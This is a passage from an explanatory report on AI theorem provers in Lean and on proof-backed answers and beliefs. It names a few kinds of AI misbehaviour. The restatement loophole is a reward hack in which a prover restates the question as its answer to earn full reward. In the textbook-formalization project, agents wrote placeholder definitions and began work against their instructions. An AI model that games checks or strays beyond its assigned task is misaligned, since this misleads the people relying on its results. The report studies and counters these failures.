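Expert iteration trains only on successes, while reinforcement learning, the general name for training on rewards, can also use failures. A common method makes several attempts at the same theorem, gives each a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if not, and compares each reward with the average. If the kernel accepts two attempts out of eight, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes each accepted attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each rejected attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

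If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, their scores all equal the average, so the weights are zero and the network does not change. A theorem is therefore useful for this kind of training only while the prover sometimes proves it and sometimes fails. NanoProof's matchmaker component addresses this by picking statements less often if the prover has never proved them or has recently proved them several times in a row. Kripner and Straka took the idea from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's much larger prover, and added a rule against statements that a single tactic can prove, since those have no shorter proof.

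Expert iteration and reinforcement learning overlap in practice. NanoProof's self-improvement phase is called reinforcement learning, but it stores only successful proofs and trains on their steps, much as expert iteration does.

### Searching over proof states

A prover that writes a whole proof at once must predict each tactic's effect, because it gets no feedback from Lean until the proof is finished. If an early tactic leaves a different goal from the one predicted, the rest of the proof is usually useless. A prover that works step by step receives the actual proof state after each tactic and can go back to try another.

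The states the search has visited form what researchers call an AND-OR tree. At any state, several tactics may be worth trying, and only one of them has to lead to a proof. But a single tactic can also leave several goals, all of which need proofs. Induction, for example, leaves one goal for the number 0 and another for the step from n to n + 1. Because the tree separates these goals, the search can keep a finished proof for 0 while it spends the rest of its time on the harder step.

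Some goals cannot be separated. Proving a ≤ c with Lean's `Nat.le_trans` requires proving a ≤ b and b ≤ c for the same b, which the prover has yet to choose. If the prover worked on the two goals separately, it might prove them for different values of b. NanoProof keeps such goals together until a tactic has fixed the value they share.

In this search, the network is both the actor, which proposes tactics for a state, and the critic, which estimates how many steps are still needed. Each round of the search goes down the tree to a promising state, tries new tactics there in Lean, discards any that give an error, and passes the critic's estimates up to the states above. Unlike a chess program, which has to make a move, a prover never has to commit to a step, because it only has to deliver a proof at the end.

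The reward for a finished proof is minus its depth, where depth is the length of the longest branch. Suppose the first tactic leaves two goals, one needing two more tactics and the other five. The proof contains eight tactics, but its depth is six. The reward therefore favours proofs that split a problem into independent parts.

NanoProof's critic cannot supply the credences that a formal belief system needs, because it learns only from finished proofs. It predicts how long a proof will be if one exists, and it still outputs a number for a false statement, which has no proof.

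The final version of NanoProof solved 50.8 per cent of the miniF2F test problems under pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The kernel can identify a correct proof among the attempts. For ordinary answers, this scoring rule would overstate the system's ability, because a user would not know which of the 16 to believe. Kripner and Straka found that the program they used to communicate with Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they now export every proof as a separate Lean file and check it again. Accepting invalid proofs is worse in training than in ordinary use, because a prover trained on them would learn to produce more.

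### AlphaProof

AlphaProof used the same kind of search as NanoProof, with more than 10,000 times as much computing power. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The network is not especially large by current standards. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical discovery, tested a slightly updated version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

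AlphaProof needed far more formal statements than people had written, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model could translate the same problem in more than one way, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at about 80 million statements.

Some of the statements a translation program produces will be false or will mean something different from the original problem, but this does little harm to training. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a false one could still lead to a proof of its negation that the kernel accepted. A mistranslated statement is still a mathematical problem to practise on. Training a prover therefore requires valid proofs but not very faithful translations, which is a large part of why it has been possible on this scale.

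DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way for several weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. For the contest itself, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, because these translations had to keep the meaning of the original problems.

AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. When its search failed to solve a problem, it generated variations, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, tried to prove those, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this test-time reinforcement learning and describes it as the same loop as before, with one problem and its variants replacing the 80 million general statements. The variants partly make up for the missing opponent by giving the prover easier statements close to the one it cannot yet prove.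 However, the network has to train again for each hard problem.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest in the competition, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions and awarded 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others. The medal comparison therefore covers the quality of the solutions but not the speed.

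Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), they acknowledge that it has limitations on difficult problems of kinds not set in competitions.

### Provers since AlphaProof

General language models improved quickly, and developers can also get strong results by training one to write Lean, without building a search over proof states. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover as mixing ordinary prose with pieces of Lean code while it works towards a proof. Kripner and Straka report that two systems from 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, solved 88.1 and 99.6 per cent of the miniF2F test problems respectively. They consider it an open question whether tree search with a small model could match large language models with the same computing power. Nobody has compared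 them fairly, and the stronger language models had far more of it.

By July 2026, this approach had produced Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), a free model with 119 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion at a time. Mistral trained it with reinforcement learning in two settings. In the first, the model receives a statement and has to prove or disprove it. It submits an attempt, reads Lean's error messages, and revises until the proof compiles or its budget runs out. In the second, it works on a whole project as a programmer would, editing files, running commands and completing half-finished proofs. A program then checks whether it has proved the theorems on a given list.

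Mistral reports that Leanstral 1.5 solves all of miniF2F and 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a hard competition for university students. It also solves 87 per cent of the graduate-level problems in FATE-H and 34 per cent of the PhD-level problems in FATE-X, two benchmarks in abstract algebra. The PutnamBench result cost about $4 per problem. By Mistral's estimate, Seed-Prover 1.5 costs at least $300 per problem in its strongest setting and solves seven fewer.

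Much of Leanstral's score comes from long attempts. Mistral gave it eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and varied how many tokens it could use in each:

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved, of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

Judged only on its 50,000-token attempts, the model would have seemed barely able to do university mathematics. Increasing the number of tokens from 200,000 to 1 million added 249 solved problems, but increasing it again to 4 million added only 94 more.

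Mistral reported these figures itself, but inflated scores are less of a worry here than for most AI benchmarks, because anyone with the proofs can run the kernel on them and check their axioms, as *Formal Conjectures* requires. It is harder to rule out that a model saw solutions during training. Kripner and Straka point out that outsiders can't check this when a company keeps its model's training texts secret. ProofBench, a test that Epoch AI follows, addresses this by keeping the 100 statements on its leaderboard private.

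Problems from new competitions also help show how much of a system's success comes from memory, since they did not exist when the developers collected the training texts. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. Memory cannot account for most of these results, though it may play a part in those on older benchmarks.

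With miniF2F solved, the harder tests now come from research mathematics. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects theorems that Lean users can state with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of additions. Most of them already have a published informal proof. Anyone may submit solutions. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the ranking with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Prover led a later version with 264. The solved theorems include Mostow's rigidity theorem, Milnor's theorem that an exotic seven-dimensional sphere exists, and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had only recently proved.

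The number of available problems also grew between the two versions, so the jump from 45 to 264 overstates the progress. The ranking is unfair to Aristotle too, because the organizer usually drops a proposed problem if a single query to Aristotle solves it. Since most of the theorems have published proofs, a prover can score well by translating a known argument and filling in its details. That is a different skill from discovering a proof, but it may be just as useful for a belief system, since most of what such a system would need to prove is already in the literature.

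### Keeping what has been proved

A prover can solve 264 theorems without building a theory. lean-eval states that it does not try to measure whether code is readable or reusable, so a solution can define everything it needs for itself and never be used again. A formal belief system, however, has to store its results in a form that later proofs can use.

In ProofEvolve, Ye and colleagues test whether stored results help, without retraining the language model. When the prover finishes part of a proof, the system turns that part into a general lemma with all its assumptions stated, has the kernel check it, and adds it to a library. A later proof can apply the lemma if the lemma's conclusion fits the current goal, and any unproved assumption becomes a new goal.

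The system also scores unfinished proofs, which eases the problem of the yes-or-no verdict. A proved goal scores 1, and an open goal for which no step has yet worked scores 0. A tactic that leaves several goals gets the average of their scores, and a goal with several possible tactics gets the score of the best one. If a theorem splits into four goals and the prover has proved three but made no progress on the fourth, the attempt scores 0.75. The total reaches 1 only when the whole theorem is proved, so the score can guide the search while still distinguishing incomplete proofs from complete ones.

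With Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model, ProofEvolve solved an average of 57.8 per cent of problems on three competition benchmarks, against 50.5 per cent for LEAP, the better of two similar systems that do not carry lemmas from one problem to the next. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of a proof library by giving a prover access to 5,546 of its own earlier proofs and testing it on 744 other theorems. Its solve rate rose by only about four percentage points when the system looked up relevant proofs, and did not rise when it picked proofs at random. Competition problems may understate the benefit of a library, since their writers design them to stand alone.

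### Formalizing a textbook

Textbooks are a better test, because their later chapters depend on the definitions and theorems of earlier ones. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize a graduate textbook by Darij Grinberg. The book is more than 500 pages long and covers algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to count and arrange things. The researchers chose it because Mathlib contains the background but little of the book's own material, so the agents had little to copy. The agents also had no internet access.

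The researchers organized the work like a software project. Each agent was one run of the language model Claude 4.5 Opus with a limited task. Sketchers read a chapter and wrote its definitions and theorems in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Provers then replaced each `sorry` with a proof. Two reviewers checked every change, one comparing the formal statements with the book and the other looking at the quality of the code. A change entered the shared library only if both approved and the whole library still compiled. An agent that got stuck could describe the obstacle in a text file, and maintainer agents worked through these files.

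After a week and about 30,000 agents, the library had some 130,000 lines of Lean and 5,900 definitions, theorems and other declarations. It included all 340 definitions and theorems that a language model had marked as important at the start. The researchers estimate the cost at about $100,000, or $200 per page, which they think is no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. The cost is uncertain because their logs do not record how often the model could reuse text it had already processed. With no reuse, it would have been $430,000. About half of the input went to agents that a restart interrupted, and the researchers believe that better organization alone could make the process three to ten times cheaper.

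Most of the serious errors were in the definitions. Early on, some agents wrote placeholders, such as a function that returns its input unchanged where the book has a complicated map. Three chapters each had their own definition of the same kind of partition. The definitions were equivalent, so this was only a nuisance, but moving everything to a common version would have meant rewriting 8,000 lines in one chapter. The agents instead kept two versions and proved them equivalent.

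The worst case was the Bender–Knuth involution, whose definition takes five pages in the book. It acts on tables of numbers whose rows never decrease from left to right. In the simplest case, a single row of 1s and 2s, it swaps the number of 1s with the number of 2s. The row 1, 2, 2, 2 becomes 1, 1, 1, 2, and applying the map again restores the original. Agents working on different parts of the book wrote two conflicting definitions, and both were wrong. One left out the rules about which entries may change. The other changed the 2s at the wrong end, which would turn 1, 2, 2, 2 into 1, 2, 1, 1 and break the rule that rows never decrease.

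The kernel accepts a wrong definition as long as it is well-formed, so it reported no error. Provers went on proving true lemmas about the wrong maps. When a lemma was false, they left comments and even counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem back to the definition and repaired it. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly to blame, because they pushed provers to finish proofs and reviewers to protect existing code. The researchers intervened a few times during the run, changing the instructions and starting extra agents to report on what was blocking progress.

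A wrong definition is a more worrying failure for a formal belief system than an unproved theorem. A system can hold hundreds of valid theorems about the wrong object, and each new theorem makes the definition harder to change. The same case also suggests a partial remedy, which is to treat a failed proof as evidence against the definitions as well as the theorem, because a wrong definition tends to make some expected theorem false. A system that connected many results would have more chances to catch such errors, if it acted on the failed proofs.

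The agents found and dealt with this error, and all 340 targets ended up with proofs. It is less certain that all 340 formal statements match the book. Every change needed a reviewer's approval, so both wrong definitions had evidently passed review. The researchers checked key statements and definitions by hand and are confident in the result overall, but they acknowledge that individual ones may be mistranslated.

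### Who chooses the statements

Grinberg chose the theorems in his book, and competition committees chose the problems in PutnamBench. The training methods in this section reward a prover for settling a given statement, but not for choosing which statements are worth settling. When the textbook agents strayed from their list, they began work on Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a board with dominoes and which the book cites without proof. An agent had written the formula in Lean without marking it as cited, so other agents saw a missing proof and, against their instructions, began to develop the large theory it requires. This is an example of Christiano's relevance problem, because the system could tell that a proof was missing but not whether anyone needed it.

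Mistral also had Leanstral write the statements itself, in a search for software bugs. A program translated code from 57 projects into Lean, and Leanstral inferred what the programmers had intended and stated it as a property of the code. It then tried four times to prove each property and, if that failed, four times to prove its negation. This found 47 properties that the code violated. Only 11 of them pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported before. In most of the other cases, Leanstral had probably stated a property that the programmers had not intended, so its disproof was correct but did not reveal a bug.

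A prover that is allowed to disprove a statement as well as prove it can determine whether the statement is true, but only by completing a proof. For the 85 PutnamBench problems that Leanstral did not solve, it produced neither a proof nor an estimate of how likely the statement was to be true.

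## Training experiments: predicting an answer and proving it

A prover needs a formal statement to prove, but a person with a question usually cannot write one, because the statement includes the answer. For example, Lean can check a proof that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, but someone asking for the greatest common divisor does not yet have the number 53 to put in the statement. Researchers call such questions answer-construction problems, and a system that solves them has to produce both the answer and the proof.

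### From a question to a proved answer

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest. The system can guess "yes", try to prove the corresponding statement and, if that fails, try to prove its negation. The answer depends on which proof the kernel accepts.

When the answer is a number or a formula, disproving one guess still leaves countless others. A common approach is to have a language model answer the question several times, write a formal statement for each different answer, and run the prover on all of them. This multiplies the computation needed for proving by the number of candidates, and it fails if the right answer is not among them. Alternatively, the formal statement can contain a blank that the prover fills in, or a single network can learn to write the answer and its proof together.

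With any of these methods, some answers end up without a proof, and the system has to decide what to do with them.

### How much a failed proof counts against an answer

Suppose a network answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A prover then tries to prove a formal statement of each answer. Assuming each formal statement means the same as its question, the prover proves 90 per cent of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

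| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 54 | 0 | 100% |
| Not proved | 6 | 40 | 13% |

A system that answers only when it has a proof would answer 54 questions correctly and abstain on the other 46, avoiding 40 wrong answers but losing 6 right ones. A formal belief system can also keep the unproved answers and lower their credence from 0.6 to 0.13.

Credence drops that much because the prover can prove most true answers. If it could prove only 10 per cent of them, it would prove 6 of the 60, and 54 of the 94 unproved answers would be right. That would put credence at 57 per cent, barely below the original 60. A failed proof is strong evidence against an answer only if the prover would probably have succeeded had the answer been right.

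An average success rate can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 85 of the 100 questions are in algebra, where the network gets 50 right and the prover proves all 50. The other 15 are in geometry, where the network gets 10 right and the prover proves only 4. Overall, the prover still proves 54 of the 60 right answers, and 6 of the 46 unproved answers are right, which gives a credence of 0.13 in an unproved answer. That is too high for algebra, where every unproved answer is wrong, and much too low for geometry, where 6 of the 11 unproved answers are right.

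If the prover also tries to prove each answer's negation, and can refute 90 per cent of the wrong answers, it refutes 36 of the 40. That leaves 10 answers unsettled, 6 right and 4 wrong, so the credence in each should again be 0.6. When a prover is equally good at proving right answers and refuting wrong ones, its failure to do either is no evidence about whether an answer is right.

### Self-proving models

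A user who knows a model scores 90 per cent on a benchmark still cannot tell whether its answer to her question is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) address this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* by training a network to answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier. The verifier is a small program that a person writes for one kind of question.

The proof can be a conversation. In an interactive proof, the verifier may ask the prover questions over several rounds, choosing them partly at random, before it accepts or rejects the answer. A Lean proof is like an interactive proof with a single message and no questions. The verifier must be fast, and checking must take less work than finding the answer, since the verifier could otherwise just compute the answer itself. It must also have two properties:

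- **Completeness:** some prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to every question, with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, called the soundness error.

"Every prover" includes one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. The verifier's designer proves both properties mathematically, so they hold regardless of how well the network is trained.

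The network's own performance is its verifiability:

ver(θ) = Pr[the verifier accepts the network's answer to *x*]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and *x* is a question drawn at random from some distribution, such as the questions users typically ask. A network is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β.

Verifiability is averaged over questions, so a network that is 0.9-self-proving may fail on every question of some rare type. Soundness holds for each question, so a wrong answer passes with probability at most *s* even if users ask questions unlike those in training, though the network may then prove far fewer of its answers. A β-self-proving network answers correctly with probability at least β − *s*, because the verifier accepts with probability at least β and wrongly accepts with probability at most *s*.

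Whoever writes the verifier decides once what counts as a correct answer to a whole class of questions, so nobody has to translate each question into Lean. But every task needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own network. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead uses trained networks as verifiers. This could cover tasks for which nobody can write a checking program, but soundness then depends on what the verifier has learned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who may make mistakes.

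Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the network learns to imitate examples that each consist of a question, its correct answer and a proof that the verifier accepted. If a fast algorithm can find the proofs, it can produce the examples. Otherwise, it may be possible to work backwards. For example, a certain kind of encryption requires a large prime *p* and the factors of *p* − 1. Factoring a large number is hard, but a program can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. A network trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the program that constructed them and do worse on other questions.

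Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε, on average, with a number of examples proportional to *C*²/ε², where *C* is the maximum length of the prover's messages. Halving this maximum length would cut the number of examples to a quarter. But the theorem assumes that the training objective is concave, which roughly means that it has no lower peaks where training can get stuck. This is generally false for deep networks, so the theorem does not guarantee that training one will work.

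The other method is Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF). The network writes an answer and a proof, and training makes everything the network wrote more likely only if the verifier accepts them. Amit and colleagues prove that, on average, these updates point in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. RLVF needs no example proofs, but as with the provers in the previous section, a network that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore start with Transcript Learning and continue with RLVF. They note that a variant called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards has since become widely used to train large language models.

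### Proving greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on greatest common divisors. The network receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and writes their greatest common divisor *y*. As a proof, it also writes two integers, *u* and *v*. The verifier accepts if *ua* + *vb* = *y* and *y* divides both *a* and *b*.

For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is the pair of coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 212 − 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be greater than 53. If the network answers 51, the verifier rejects it because 51 does not divide 212. The number 1 divides both, but the verifier would reject any proof for it because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is therefore zero.

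The researchers trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

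RLVF was by far the slowest method, taking four million training steps and more than a month on a single graphics processor. It also started from a weaker network than the one in the second row. The paper gives the starting network's verifiability as 40 per cent in one place and 48 per cent in another.

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller one. An extended version also keeps track of the numbers needed for the proof. In the last row of the table, the training examples show the first few steps of this calculation before the proof. These runs took about 75 minutes each. Those few steps complete the calculation for some pairs, but the networks proved the answer for a larger share of pairs, so they did more than copy the steps they had seen.

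In this experiment, a failed proof was weak evidence against an answer. After plain Transcript Learning, 39.7 per cent of the answers had no accepted proof. Since all the proved answers were right and 98.8 per cent were right overall, about 97 per cent of the unproved answers were right. With intermediate steps, 4 per cent of answers lacked a proof, and about 65 per cent of those were right. The network was much better at finding the divisor than *u* and *v*. It also writes the divisor before the proof, so it could be constructing the proof after it has settled on the answer.

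### The restatement loophole and joint proofs

When a formal statement leaves the answer blank for the prover to fill in, the prover can exploit a loophole by restating the question as the answer. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example "find all real *x* such that *x*² = 4". The formal version says that the set of such numbers equals some set, which the prover has to supply. The intended answer is {−2, 2}, but the prover can write "the set of all *x* such that *x*² = 4", and Lean accepts this because every set equals itself.

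A more careful formal statement of the same kind would not help, because the two answers are the same set written in different ways, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. A prover trained with reinforcement learning will tend to adopt this shortcut, since it earns the full reward without solving anything. Comparing the prover's answer with a known one would prevent this, but a user with a real question has no known answer.

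Lin and colleagues restrict the form of the answer instead. Their prover receives a list of candidate answers from another language model and a formal statement with a blank for the answer. If all the candidates are whole numbers or decimals, the prover may propose another whole number or decimal that is not on the list, since a number such as 3 cannot restate the question. For questions whose answers are sets or formulas, the prover has to choose from the list, so it cannot answer correctly if the right answer is missing.

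In one attempt, the prover reasons about the problem, lists the values it predicts its proof will work for, and writes a single proof for all of them. A program puts the first two values into the blank in turn and has Lean check the proof with each. During training, the reward is 1 if Lean accepts one value and 2 if it accepts two different ones. An attempt in the right format with no accepted value gets 0.1, and an invalid one gets 0. The reward is higher for two values because the researchers wanted the prover to find mistranslated statements, which are revealed when Lean accepts two values for a question that has only one right answer.

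The researchers trained two small provers, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 630 competition problems. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the formal statements, and each method had up to eight attempts per problem. Given candidate answers from the weakest of four language models, the smaller trained prover found and proved the right answer to 40.5 per cent of the problems. The original version, working on one candidate at a time, did so for 34.6 per cent. Across both provers, the joint method matched the final accuracy of the one-at-a-time method using 16,400 tokens per problem instead of 104,700.

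Proposing new answers helps most when the list lacks the right one. In a separate test, the researchers removed the right answer from every list and used smaller open models to write the formal statements. Allowing new answers raised the share of statements with an accepted proof from 6.6 to 22.3 per cent. The 6.6 per cent must have been proofs of wrong answers, since the lists contained only wrong answers. When every list included the right answer, allowing new ones added only 1.8 percentage points.

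Lin and colleagues also tested a system that uses a proved answer if it has one and otherwise takes the most common of the language model's eight answers. How much the proofs helped depended on the language model. For the weakest one, the smaller prover raised accuracy from 52.9 per cent with voting alone to 59.8 per cent. For the strongest one, the larger prover raised accuracy only from 94.1 to 94.7 per cent. There, Lean accepted a proof of the right answer for just 46.5 per cent of the problems, so roughly nine in ten of the answers chosen by vote were right. A failed proof was again weak evidence of a mistake, because the language model was much better at these problems than the prover.

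When a strong model wrote the formal statements, only about 1 per cent of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong. The assumption in the example of 100 guesses, that the prover never proves a wrong answer, was therefore nearly true in this case.

### When proofs cover only a few of the answers

The assumption failed badly with a weaker translator. In Bourigault, Ji and colleagues' *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the formal statements for 378 short-answer problems. Another model of the same size had answered each problem 32 times. The researchers grouped equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and had the system try to prove the four most common answers to each problem. It then selected the most common one that had a proof.

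They call the share of the 32 solutions whose answer has a proof the "proved coverage". If 20 solutions give 1/2, 12 give 3/4, and only 3/4 has a proof, the proved coverage is 12/32, or 0.375. The selected answer was usually right when coverage was high and usually wrong when it was low:

| Proved coverage | Problems | With at least one proof | Selected answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 283 | 10 | 20% |
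| 0.25 to 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.75 or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

The 20 per cent in the first row is two right answers out of ten, and the middle rows are based on even fewer answers, so the results do not show at what coverage selection by proof becomes reliable. But the difference between two out of ten and 82 out of 85 is too large to be luck.

A proved answer can still be wrong, because the formal statement may not mean the same thing as the question. For a problem whose answer is 129, one proved statement claimed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. It could also be proved with 130 in place of 129. One annotator checked a sample of 45 examples by hand, and the researchers estimate from this that about 43 per cent of the proved statements matched their problems.

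Coverage matters because a formal statement may not match its question. If every statement matched, a proof of 3/4 would establish the answer, even if most of the solutions had given 1/2. When statements are often wrong, a proof of an unpopular answer is more likely to come from a bad translation than from a rare correct solution. High coverage means that the vote and the proof agree, so it is less likely that both are wrong.

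Bourigault and colleagues treat answers without a proof as unresolved rather than false, and their data support this. The system tried to prove 1,403 answers and succeeded with 140. For 992 of the others, it never produced a well-formed Lean statement, so the search for a proof could not begin. When the researchers kept the same answers but switched to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a translator specialized in proving, the share of problems with at least one proof rose from 28 to 79 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter version of that translator reached only 64 per cent. Its statements were well-formed about as often, but the fixed set of tactics could prove fewer of them.

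The researchers then built CovCal, a rule for deciding when to abstain. It accepts a proved answer only if enough of the solutions have well-formed statements, enough have proofs, and the proved answer is far enough ahead of the most common unproved answer. If two different answers to the same problem have proofs, CovCal rejects both. The researchers chose the thresholds using problems with known answers. CovCal uses them only if a statistical test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 15 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong.

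The test has two versions. The strict one compares 125 combinations of thresholds on the same problems, so it has to allow for one of them doing well by chance. The other chooses one combination on separate problems and tests only that one. With the first translator, there were so few proofs that the strict version failed on all 20 random divisions of the data, while the other passed on 12. In those 12, CovCal accepted about 21 per cent of the problems and got 93 per cent of those right. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the strict version passed on 17 divisions and the other on all 20. CovCal then accepted about 48 per cent of the problems and got 98 per cent of those right.

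This guarantee is weaker than the soundness of a self-proving model's verifier. It limits only the average error among accepted answers, and it holds only if new problems are similar in difficulty and kind to the ones used to set the thresholds.

CovCal also did little better than counting votes. Choosing the most common answer was right on 91 per cent of the problems. Abstaining when the vote was close meant answering 89 per cent of the problems and getting 97 per cent of those right. That is far more problems than CovCal answered with either translator, at nearly the same accuracy as CovCal with the better one. Proofs would be more useful on problems where the most common answer is often wrong, but those problems tend to be hard, and proofs are scarcer for hard problems. With the first translator, average proved coverage fell from 0.44 on the easiest problems to 0.16 on the hardest.

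## Experiments on formal beliefs about the everyday world

The provers in the last two sections started from axioms that mathematicians already accept. A question about animals, taxes or medicine needs other premises too, and some of them may be false. Here is a Lean theorem about a penguin called Pingu:

```lean
theorem pingu_flies (Animal : Type) (Bird Flies : Animal → Prop) (pingu : Animal)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Bird x → Flies x) (h2 : Bird pingu) : Flies pingu := by
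  exact h1 pingu h2
```

`∀ x` means "for every x", so `h1` is the premise that all birds fly. `h2` is the premise that Pingu is a bird. The term `h1 pingu` proves that if Pingu is a bird, then Pingu flies, and applying it to `h2` completes the proof. The kernel accepts the proof, and the axiom list is empty. But Pingu is a penguin and can't fly, so this valid proof reaches a false conclusion from the false premise `h1`.

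The kernel would still accept the proof if we added "Pingu does not fly" as a third premise. The premises would then contradict each other, so any statement would follow from them, including that Pingu is a fish. A program can detect that the three premises cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which one to give up. Replacing `h1` with "most birds fly" would make the premise true, but the conclusion would no longer follow. Many general claims about the everyday world have similar exceptions.

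Researchers have tried to make a network's own beliefs consistent and have had networks translate premises into logic so that a solver can draw the conclusions. Much of this work dates from 2021 to 2023 and used networks far weaker than today's, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Repairing a network's answers with a solver

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a store of explicit beliefs to Macaw, a question-answering network. They asked Macaw yes-or-no questions, such as whether a poodle is a dog, and stored each answer with Macaw's confidence in it. They also gave the system 2,612 rules about animals and plants, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". The rules came from public databases of words and everyday facts, and the researchers selected most of them by hand.

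Two answers contradict each other if they break a rule. To resolve contradictions, the system uses a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that labels each statement true or false to minimize the total penalty. The penalty for changing one of the network's answers is the network's confidence in that answer, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight.

Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.95 that Pingu is a bird and 0.7 that Pingu does not fly, and the rule that birds fly has a weight of 0.5. The rule has the lowest of the three values, so the solver breaks it, keeping both answers and treating Pingu as an exception. If the rule's weight were 0.8, the second answer would have the lowest value, and the solver would change that instead. The system's beliefs would then be consistent, but they would include the belief that Pingu flies.

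Each answer appears in many rules. Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. It had also answered that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, and the solver rejected "vertebrate" instead. But many weak rules can outweigh a correct answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver changed this because rats have tails and catch mice.

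The researchers tested the system on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants. They measured consistency as the share of rules whose conclusion the system believed, among those whose condition it believed. The solver raised consistency from 72.5 to 96.0 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8 per cent on the F1 score, which combines the share of true sentences that the system accepts with the share of accepted sentences that are true. When the system also gave Macaw relevant earlier answers with each new question, the F1 score reached 86.6 per cent.

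The test favoured the solver in two ways. First, Macaw accepted too many sentences. It accepted about 98 per cent of the true ones, but only about 54 per cent of the sentences it accepted were true. Rules that a thing cannot belong to two incompatible kinds are well suited to removing errors like "a poodle is a bathroom", which Macaw accepted. Second, the researchers labelled only some of the sentences by hand and used the rules to infer the other labels, so a system that follows the rules will tend to agree with the labels. The experiment shows that good rules from outside a network can correct it, but it is weak evidence that consistency alone makes beliefs more accurate.

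### When the network supplies its own premises

Nobody has written such rules for most subjects. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) trained a network with 11 billion parameters to propose premises for a given claim. For "a suit of armour conducts electricity", it proposed "a suit of armour is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity". The system then uses the same network to score whether each premise is true and whether the claim follows from them, and multiplies the scores.

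Suppose the premises score 0.95 and 0.98 and the inference scores 0.97, for a product of about 0.90. If the network gives the claim only 0.6 when queried directly, the argument raises the system's confidence in the claim, so the system keeps the argument. It then tries to support the premises in the same way, up to three levels deep. For a multiple-choice question, the system does this for every option and picks the option with the highest-scoring argument.

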